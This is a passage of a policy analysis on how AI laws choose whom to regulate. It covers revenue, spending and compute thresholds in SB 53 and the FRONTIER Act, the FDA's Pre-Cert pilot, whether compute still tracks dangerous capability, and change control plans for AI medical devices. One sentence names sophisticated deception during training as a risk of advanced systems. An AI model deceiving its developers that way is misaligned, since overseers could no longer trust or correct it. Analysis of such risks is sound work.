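A capability definition can discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one brings new duties. A company that the law already covers can't escape it by not looking. The law could also require the company to report regularly on any major new abilities it has found in the models it is training, storing or deploying. This duty would apply whether or not an updated model counts as a new one.

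The main American precedents are in finance and insurance, where many rules depend on the size of the institution. Drug regulation, by contrast, applies mainly to individual products. Ball and Ramakrishnan's explanation is that a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight by mismanaging itself, whereas a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does next. They think a widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on the company's continuing work against jailbreaks and other attacks.

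The comparison is weaker for models whose weights a company publishes. Once other people have copies, the company can no longer monitor how they use the model or add safeguards to it, so the model is more like the drug.

### A trigger based on spending

The Carnegie paper includes sample wording for a statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on a defined kind of AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the statute would cover a well-funded new company before its first large training run.

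The spending must go toward models trained on extensive, diverse data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of matching typical human ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks. A bank that spent $1 billion on fraud detection software would not qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest a law could instead count only spending on computing, or combine several tests.

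A spending test avoids arguments about how to count operations but creates new ones about accounting. For example, a large technology company that uses the same data center for search, advertising and model training would have to decide how much of the cost belongs to each.

A developer might also divide its spending among several subsidiaries so that none of them reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with such maneuvers. Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, and banking rules treat companies under common control as connected. They add that an attempt to evade the law would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

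### Revenue and spending tests in current laws

The three state laws use revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require $100 million in yearly revenue for a company to count as a "large developer", which was meant to spare smaller startups (California Assembly, 2025). The enacted version raised the threshold to $500 million. Illinois modeled its law on those of California and New York (Dougherty, 2026). All three states now use the $500 million threshold.

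Many of the duties in SB 53 concern the company's conduct. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights, governs itself and manages the risks of using its own models. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

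But however large a company is, SB 53 covers it only if it has trained, or is training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the drawbacks of a model-based threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same compute requirement but adds an AI spending test to the revenue test. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Very large frontier developers must also hire a federally licensed verifier, which can see their unredacted records at any time.

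The bill counts spending on AI training, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. Unlike the Carnegie proposal, it includes spending on AI that isn't general-purpose, so what the bank spends on these activities for its fraud-detection software would count.

The table applies the tests to four invented companies. The first three have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Revenue and spending are 36-month totals, spread evenly over the period, and all AI spending goes toward general-purpose models.

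| Company | States' higher tier | FRONTIER Act, large developer | Carnegie paper's $1 billion trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending | No | Yes | No |
| The same lab with $30 million in revenue | No | No | No |
| Retailer with $1.8 billion in revenue and $200 million in AI spending | Yes | No | No |
| Technology company with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending, whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations | No | No | Yes |

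The lab's yearly revenue is below $500 million in both versions. Cutting it from $60 million to $30 million takes the lab out of the FRONTIER Act's large tier, even though the lab spends just as much and may have the same models. It would keep only the basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents, which California requires within 15 days of discovery. It would not have to publish a safety framework or pay for an audit.

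Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A lab funded by investors could spend $20 billion and stay out of every higher tier until it had something to sell. Because the federal bill's revenue floor is low, few companies able to spend $1 billion on AI would fall below it, but those few would be labs that use their models mainly in-house, where outsiders can observe them least.

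The retailer, by contrast, has the heavier duties despite spending a tenth as much on AI as the lab, because the state laws count its grocery sales the same as revenue from AI. The technology company has the largest AI budget of the four but no duties under the state laws or the federal bill, because none of its models passes 10^26 operations.

The laws also differ in how quickly they take a developer's growth into account. California uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. If a company's revenue grew from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it would not become a large developer until January 2028. The federal bill recalculates both figures on the first day of each month. After the act's first year, a developer that newly reached the large tier would have 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor.

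California's law and the federal bill both count the revenue of affiliates, and the federal bill also counts their spending, which makes it harder to evade the tests by splitting up a company. California includes companies under direct or indirect control. The federal bill refers only to control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. Congress could easily correct this.

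Supporters of size tests mostly argue from fairness and cost. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it recognizes that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In October 2026, the investor David Sacks made a similar point about Anthropic's draft federal bill, which had a threshold of 10^25 operations. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A spending test would answer that objection because it would exempt startups that trained their models cheaply.

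### The FDA's trial of certifying companies

In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot program called Pre-Cert to test whether it could review medical software faster by first assessing the company that made it. An FDA official quoted by RAPS said the aim was to make better use of "what we can learn about an organization, rather than just about a product". According to Healthcare Innovation, the agency was considering whether certified companies could submit less evidence for new products or, in some cases, skip premarket review.

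The FDA said more than 100 companies had expressed interest. It chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The number stayed below ten because a federal paperwork law requires agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more organizations the same questions.

FDA staff began by visiting each company for two days, RAPS reported. According to the agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), they spoke to people in departments including software engineering, security, clinical affairs and customer service, and examined the measurements the companies used to manage their own work. The FDA identified 250 of these measurements, including ones for complaints, software defects, security and how often a company had to withdraw an update. It considered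 a company more mature if it could show that it had changed a device because of its measurements than if it could show only that it followed its written procedures.

The FDA then tested whether these appraisals could replace part of the usual evidence. It reexamined past applications. For new devices, it planned to compare mock applications based partly on the appraisals with ordinary De Novo reviews. Every real application still went through the ordinary process, so the trial did not affect any device's authorization.

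The FDA learned a good deal from the appraisals about how companies developed software, but not enough about whether a particular product worked. The agency concluded that appraisals could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It also needed more work before it could identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. With a product like Epic's sepsis predictor, a company could track defects and complaints carefully and still test the product against a poor definition of sepsis.

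American device law caused other problems. It classifies products by type, regardless of who makes them, and the FDA could formally try the new approach only through the De Novo route. If the FDA had authorized a Pre-Cert company's device with special controls designed for the pilot, those controls would have applied to every equivalent device, including devices from companies it had never appraised. The agency also had few devices to study, because the pilot had only nine participants and one route to market, and it could not require companies to provide information beyond what existing law required.

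In September 2022, the FDA ended the pilot and said the approach was not practical without new legislation. It suggested that a new law could add to the existing routes without replacing them. Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the agency, later argued in *Digital Health Precertification* for reviving the program with more support from Congress.

Some of the pilot's difficulties arose because the FDA deliberately avoided fixing its criteria at the start, which left the early appraisals too vague to support decisions. The legal obstacles would not affect an AI law that defined its regulated class by company from the beginning. The pilot is therefore weak evidence against using a company's size to decide who has duties. It is stronger evidence against letting a developer with a good safety record skip tests of its models, since even the FDA, with access to the companies'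 own data, could not judge a product well enough from the quality of its maker.

### Dangerous models from small companies

A small or new company could still build a dangerous model. MegaSyn, the drug-design tool that could search for toxic molecules, needed very little compute. General-purpose models are also becoming cheaper to train. On the price trend that Heim and Koessler cite, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $7 million by 2031, less than 1 percent of the Carnegie paper's spending threshold.

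Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about evasion. They accept that regulating the largest developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely. But they argue it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks that older ones don't, such as sophisticated deception during training, and because society would still need to learn what those systems can do.

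Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of companies were building models with dangerous abilities, such as biological ones, a second law could cover those companies. If many people had such models, governments might consider strict limits on possessing or using them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that these limits could threaten personal liberty and doubt that they would work without close international coordination. They are more confident about investing in defenses for critical infrastructure, including some that use frontier models.

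This reply justifies special duties for the largest developers, but it does not justify exempting everyone else. Under the state laws, the company with the $7 million model would at least have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, because its model passed 10^26 operations. Under a law based only on spending, it would have no duties.

Adapting someone else's model costs even less. Suppose a startup downloads a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, then uses another 10^23 to train it on data about pathogens. The startup does not appear to be a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition depends on how much computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. If the original company is a large developer, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks by the time it releases the weights. That assessment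 could consider how others might modify the model, but the company would have to anticipate that someone would train it on pathogen data.

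## Whether training compute still tracks dangerous capability

Every frontier law in force uses training compute at least as a first test, so whether these laws cover the right models depends on how well compute still predicts what a model can do. Fixed thresholds are becoming less reliable because growing training budgets push more ordinary models above them, while better methods allow dangerous models to stay below them. Raising the threshold would ease the first problem but worsen the second.

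### How many models pass the thresholds

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that the total computing power going into AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 percent of it would go toward training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes based on data from 296 models from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent of all training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the most uncertain inputs.

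The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Erben and colleagues wanted the EU's top tier to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The median forecast is that it will cover almost 80 by the end of 2026.

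The actual model counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell within the ranges given by Kumar and Manning's method. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. They think their medians are probably too low, since the database they used includes only notable models. But the laws would not apply to some of the models they counted, such as those available only in China.

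Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. It projected 235 by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. The two forecasts are close, but they aren't independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database.

Available counts of models above these compute levels are out of date. A list by Epoch AI that stops around mid-2025 contains 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough public estimate of its training compute, and that existing estimates can be wrong by a factor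 of 30. Outsiders therefore can't check whether about 24 models have now passed 10^26, as Kumar and Manning expected.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of models covered steadier than a fixed one would. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. They note that the choice between the two depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute amount of compute or from its position relative to the leading models.

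### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

If better methods cut the compute needed for an ability by a factor of g each year, a model that first took C₀ operations takes this many after t years:

C = C₀ / g^t

If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later (10^26 / 3^2). A new model with that ability would be far below the American threshold and barely above the European one.

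Estimates of g vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of about 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, from research published in 2024, and *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table applies the formula to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
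|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

One way to measure the gain is to pick a level of ability, find the first model that reached it, and look for later models that reached it with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this approach to check its own estimates. The approach only works when researchers know how much compute each model took, and they mostly no longer know this for the leading models.

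How much a developer gains from better training methods may also depend on its size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 could come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: a switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If so, small developers gain less from better methods than the averages suggest, and dangerous abilities would spread to cheap training runs more slowly. The evidence is partly extrapolation, and it does little to support the 10^26 threshold, which applies to large developers.

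The two trends would move a compute threshold in opposite directions. The *International AI Safety Report* says that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A threshold of 10^26 that kept pace with those models would rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a threshold that tracked a fixed ability would instead fall to 1.1 × 10^25. The second figure is 225 times smaller than the first, so no single threshold can track both the largest models and a fixed ability.

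The current compute thresholds also don't fit the laws' purposes well. The EU's threshold is lower than SB 53's, even though the EU compares models with the most advanced ones and SB 53 aims to prevent particular harms.

If a law lowered its compute threshold as the training compute needed for a given ability fell, it would soon cover many models. By May 2025, Epoch AI had found at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. *The Closing Window* warns that training could eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors, and that regulating by compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

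### Ability from reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

The case for compute thresholds assumes that models with lower loss are more capable. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models and proposed that developers use loss, among other measures, to set common limits on their progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that pre-training loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterward.

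oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures from this reply. A lower loss is better, and a higher score on the capability index means a more able model.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

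These figures are strong evidence against Heim and Koessler's 2024 proposal to count only pre-training compute. They are weaker evidence against the current laws, which also count compute used for reinforcement learning. Under those laws, o3's total is higher than its pre-training compute, but OpenAI has not said by how much, so it is unclear whether total training compute would have ranked the four models correctly.

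Kaplan also warns in the reply that a limit on pre-training loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A threshold on total training compute avoids that incentive, but it still gives developers a reason to get more capability from distillation and inference, which count only partly or not at all toward the threshold.

Pre-training has not stalled. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that pre-training was stalling and warned that laws built around it would lose their effect as companies turned to reasoning models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The data come from 13 models, tested on text from OpenAI's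 codebase.

Compute thresholds would track this acceleration if it came from larger training runs, but not if it came from better methods. As Ritchie points out, outsiders can't tell which is the case until companies publish how much compute they use.

Some small models are also far more capable than their training compute suggests. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably each took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, although o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and math. Distillation can also produce such models.

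More inference compute, the computation a trained model uses each time it answers or acts, can make a model more capable without further training. The model can reason for longer, try a problem many times or work through a long task with tools. At about two operations per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion parameters uses roughly 8 × 10^17 operations to generate a million tokens. A thousand such attempts would take 8 × 10^20 operations, about 0.002 percent of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the model in the earlier example. An attacker who needs only one success could find those attempts well worthwhile.

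*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) surveyed the thresholds in the EU AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them accounts for inference. The thresholds in the American state laws don't either. The EU's rule on private synthetic data is a partial exception.

Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, describes four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it already has, or use an unusually large amount of compute for inference. Ansari suggests extra inference might let a developer train with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26, but doesn't present this as a measured result.

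Running models at length is also getting easier. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing capacity itself grew 2.6-fold.

Adding an inference threshold to the law would be difficult. A developer can plan a training run, but it can't know how long every customer will run the model, and customers who download a model can run it on their own machines. Cloud companies could monitor use, but Ansari notes that checking individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking training runs does. Ansari would keep training thresholds as an initial screen and add controls on how people run the models. Of the 20 such controls in the paper, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari rates none as adequate against a highly capable state running its own models.

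### Whether the largest training runs still come first

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker gave the first full statement of the objection to compute thresholds. According to Ansari, Hooker called them shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable. More compute doesn't always mean more risk, and developers can improve a model after training it. On this view, updating the number would not fix the threshold, because no number would correspond to the same level of risk for long.

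Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this and still use thresholds as a first filter. They argue that the largest training runs still produce the first models with a new ability, and that models trained with less compute catch up only later. If so, regulators who set a threshold near the frontier would learn of the new ability in time to test the model and prepare defenses, even if the threshold missed the later models. The Institute for Law & AI's warning about models trained at a new scale rests on similar reasoning.

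The evidence is mixed. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, five months before Grok 3 became the first known model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The o1 model had about the same pre-training loss as GPT-4o, so its large gain in ability did not come from an unusually large pre-training run. This shows that general ability can jump without such a run, but not that a dangerous ability has appeared that way.

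Anthropic has since provided more direct evidence. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less, according to posts quoted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the figure includes reinforcement learning.

If models below 10^26 did push the frontier, the defenders' argument no longer reliably supports the American threshold. But the statement covers most but not all Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov replied on the same page that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more training compute than that. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, so if it exceeded 10^26, the threshold covered the first model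 with that ability.

The American state laws would still apply to Anthropic if even one of its models exceeded 10^26 training operations, because the laws place duties on the company. But important parts of SB 53 might not cover its other models, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes only frontier models. Any Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would exceed the EU threshold.

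### Comparing compute with tests of dangerous ability

A direct test of whether training compute tracks dangerous capability would compare models' compute with their results on tests of dangerous abilities. For current models, one or the other is usually missing. For example, both of OpenAI's Astra models took over the simulated Zero Energy network, but OpenAI has not published their training compute.

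The same problem affects Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users. This is easier than finding a flaw without a patch, but still dangerous for anyone who has not updated the browser. The report does not state GLM 5.3's training compute, so the result can't show whether either threshold would cover a model with this ability.

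Many of the older compute estimates can't be used to test whether compute still tracks capability, because they already assume that it does. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates also differ from the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold.

To settle whether training compute still tracks dangerous capability, developers would have to disclose the compute they used for pre-training and for reinforcement learning, and evaluators would have to give all the models the same tests with the same limits on inference. Repeating the tests with larger limits would show how much ability comes from running a model for longer. Researchers could then see how much training compute went into the first model to pass each test, and how soon a model below the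 compute threshold passed it too. A gap of a year or more would support using compute as an early warning, but a gap of a few weeks would leave regulators almost no time to act.

The European Commission is well placed to make this comparison because it already receives compute estimates and can evaluate models itself. Its figures would include models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which the American laws leave out.

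## Updates after approval: the medical device record

When the FDA authorizes a medical device, it judges the version the company tested. If the device contains a learning algorithm, the company could retrain it the next day and supply hospitals with software the agency has never reviewed. The Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) that the agency's system assumes a device will stay largely the same while people use it.

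### The 2019 debate about freezing algorithms

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use machine learning. The agency proposed that a company applying for authorization could describe the changes it expected to make later and how it would make and test them. The FDA could then approve those changes in advance.

*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) criticized this approach later that year. It describes a choice between a "locked" regime, in which a company may sell only the version that the regulator reviewed, and an "adaptive" one, in which it may sell an algorithm that adjusts to changing conditions. The paper argues that this distinction misses the central risks, because a locked algorithm can become less accurate without any change to its code.

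One cause is concept drift, a change in how the data relate to the outcome. For example, if a hospital told its doctors to order antibiotics earlier, an order would become weaker evidence of sepsis. A frozen program that relied on such orders, as Epic's first sepsis predictor did, would still give them the same weight. Another cause is covariate shift, in which the patients or equipment differ from those in the training data. A model can also be unstable, so that small differences in its input produce large differences in its output.

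Babic and colleagues wanted regulators and companies to monitor these systems continuously where people use them. They weren't arguing that companies should update freely. Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* quotes their warning that subtle, often unrecognized changes to a model's parameters can also cause large and costly mistakes.

The FDA turned its proposal into a formal program, but it has moved more slowly on monitoring. In September 2025 the agency was still asking the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress has since told it to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee that performance. Companies still generally lock their algorithms after authorization, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI. The FDA therefore has much more experience with updates that a company prepares and tests before release than with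 software that keeps learning on its own.

### Which changes need a new submission

A company must submit a new 510(k) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. The test is broader for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the approval. The company makes the initial decision about whether its change meets the test.

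The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is meant to help manufacturers decide whether a software change to a cleared device needs a new submission. Under the 2016 draft, RAPS reported, a submission would usually be unnecessary for a security fix that affects nothing else or a change that only restores the device to its cleared specifications. A change would likely need a submission if it could create a hazard, require a new safety measure or affect how the device works clinically.

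Companies usually retrain a model to change how well it works, so retraining often requires a submission. The median wait for AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024 was 151 days (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). At that pace, a company that retrained its software every three months would finish the next version before the FDA had cleared the last one.

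On December 29, 2022, Congress allowed some changes to be made without a new submission. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a change qualifies if it is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already approved or cleared. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get an unsafe or ineffective device authorized by promising to improve it. A device cleared through the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

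### What a change control plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is the main guidance on plans for AI devices. It recommends three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 reissue keeps:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the company expects from it.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
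- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others.

The FDA recommends that a company describe a limited number of specific changes that it can test. These may include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting the same kind of data from new equipment, or improving performance for a group of patients the device already serves. The description should explain whether people or software will make each change, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A company could therefore have several versions of one authorized device in use, each adjusted to a different hospital.

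The protocol must set the pass marks before the company runs the tests, and the company must keep the test data separate from the training data. If an update fails and the company can't resolve the problem, it must record the failure and not release the update. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the company may repeat the test if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Repeating the test makes sense if a corrupted file spoiled the results, but this exception also lets the company judge which failures count.

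A plan can't take a device outside its intended use. The FDA also generally expects the indications for use (the condition and patients the device is for) to stay the same, because it thinks most changes to them would be too hard to assess in advance. The final guidance allows a few exceptions, such as naming an additional device that works with the software.

A company that makes a significant change outside its plan, or makes a planned change without following the protocol, will probably need a new submission. Selling the changed device without one can be illegal, and the FDA may seize the device or seek a court order. But the company runs the tests and keeps the records itself. When it later applies to sell another version, the FDA expects a summary of the changes made under the plan and does not intend to review them again. The system therefore depends heavily on companies testing honestly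 and on the FDA having chosen good tests at the start.

### An X-ray program under a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves the worrying images up the radiologist's queue. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it to catch more misplaced tubes and work with more X-ray machines. The FDA leaves the target percentages blank, so those in the table are invented. The last row adapts an example about ventilator software. Sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes that the program catches.

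| Change | What the plan requires | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new X-rays | Sensitivity rises from 80% to 88% on images the model has not seen | No, if it passes |
| Accept images from a new make of X-ray machine | Performance is statistically equivalent to that on the existing machines | No, if it passes |
| Also detect pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) | Nothing, because the plan doesn't mention it | Yes |
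| Retrain, but use a different method to decide which tubes were really misplaced | The method in the protocol | Yes |

The size of the test matters as much as the target. Suppose the company tests the retrained program on 50 X-rays with misplaced tubes, and the program catches 44, or 88 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 76 to 94 percent, so the program may be no better than before. If it catches 176 of 200, the score is the same, but the interval narrows to about 83 to 92 percent, which is good evidence of an improvement. If the plan gave only the target, the company could pass with a test too small to show that the program had improved.

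In the FDA's example, the program detects pneumothorax as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, and the company trained it on the same set of images. The company still needs a new submission because the agency has never considered the risks of using the program to detect pneumothorax or how the company tested it.

In another example, a company retrains software that raises an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The alarm doesn't become more accurate, but the company notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins, which nobody had planned. Advertising this ability would require a new submission, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. The example leaves open whether the company could release the retrained model without mentioning the new ability.

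### A real update to lung software

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyzes chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized the first version and its change control plan through the De Novo route. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which IMVARIA developed under the plan.

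The update went well beyond retraining. IMVARIA added a second neural network of a different design, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When the lung measurement is missing, the software uses the first version. Because the purpose stayed the same, a plan could cover even this much change to the technology.

IMVARIA tested both versions on the scans of the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required the company to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the new version's sensitivity and specificity were less than 10 percentage points below the old version's. (Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears.)

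| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed, but these differences are too small to show that it is better. A 10-point margin is also generous for software that finds only 41 percent of cases. Given the uncertainty in this test, version 2 could probably have passed with a sensitivity 4 points lower than version 1's. Losses of that size could add up over several updates if each version were compared only with the one before. To prevent this, the FDA recommends that companies compare each update with the original version as well as the previous one.

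The scans came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018. Using the same patients makes the comparison between versions fair, but it can't show how well either version works with today's patients and scanners, which is the concern Babic and colleagues raised. Some of the researchers worked for IMVARIA.

### How many devices have plans

Three studies have counted the AI devices with change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) used FDA databases for *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Eglovitch (2026) reports their figures in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 2024. A preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, covers radiology, the field with the most AI devices.

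| Study | Devices examined | Devices with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 | 43 (5.4%) |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 | 28 (16.7%) |
| Radiology preprint | 870 AI devices listed through April 2026 | 34 (3.9%) |

The counts conflict. If 28 devices received plans in 2024, Dabek and colleagues' total leaves only 15 for 2023 and 2025 combined, but the preprint found 22 in radiology in 2025 alone. The figure from Almarie and colleagues is probably too high, or they counted plans differently. The FDA's records add to the problem because the agency's database and summaries were inconsistent for 9 of the 34 radiology devices. The preprint's percentage is low partly because it includes devices from before plans existed. Still, all three studies found plans for only a small minority of devices.

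Most planned changes in radiology involve retraining on new data, supporting more equipment or improving the algorithm. None of the public summaries describes continuous monitoring or gives a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The FDA asks companies to identify any triggers for retraining in the plan itself, so confidential documents may contain some. In Dabek and colleagues' sample, 72 percent of the plans had public descriptions of the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users.

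The reasons for the low uptake are unclear. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that other barriers remain unidentified. In its analysis of the 2024 guidance, the law firm Ropes & Gray doubted that the large amount of up-front work would lead to faster updates, and warned that the FDA's reliance on individual consultations could produce inconsistent advice and discourage some companies. The counts don't show why uptake is low, how often companies have used their plans, or whether patients benefited.

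### What recalls can show

Recalls show some of what goes wrong after authorization. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarizes a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized through November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3 percent), in 182 recall events. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delayed or lost device functions. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

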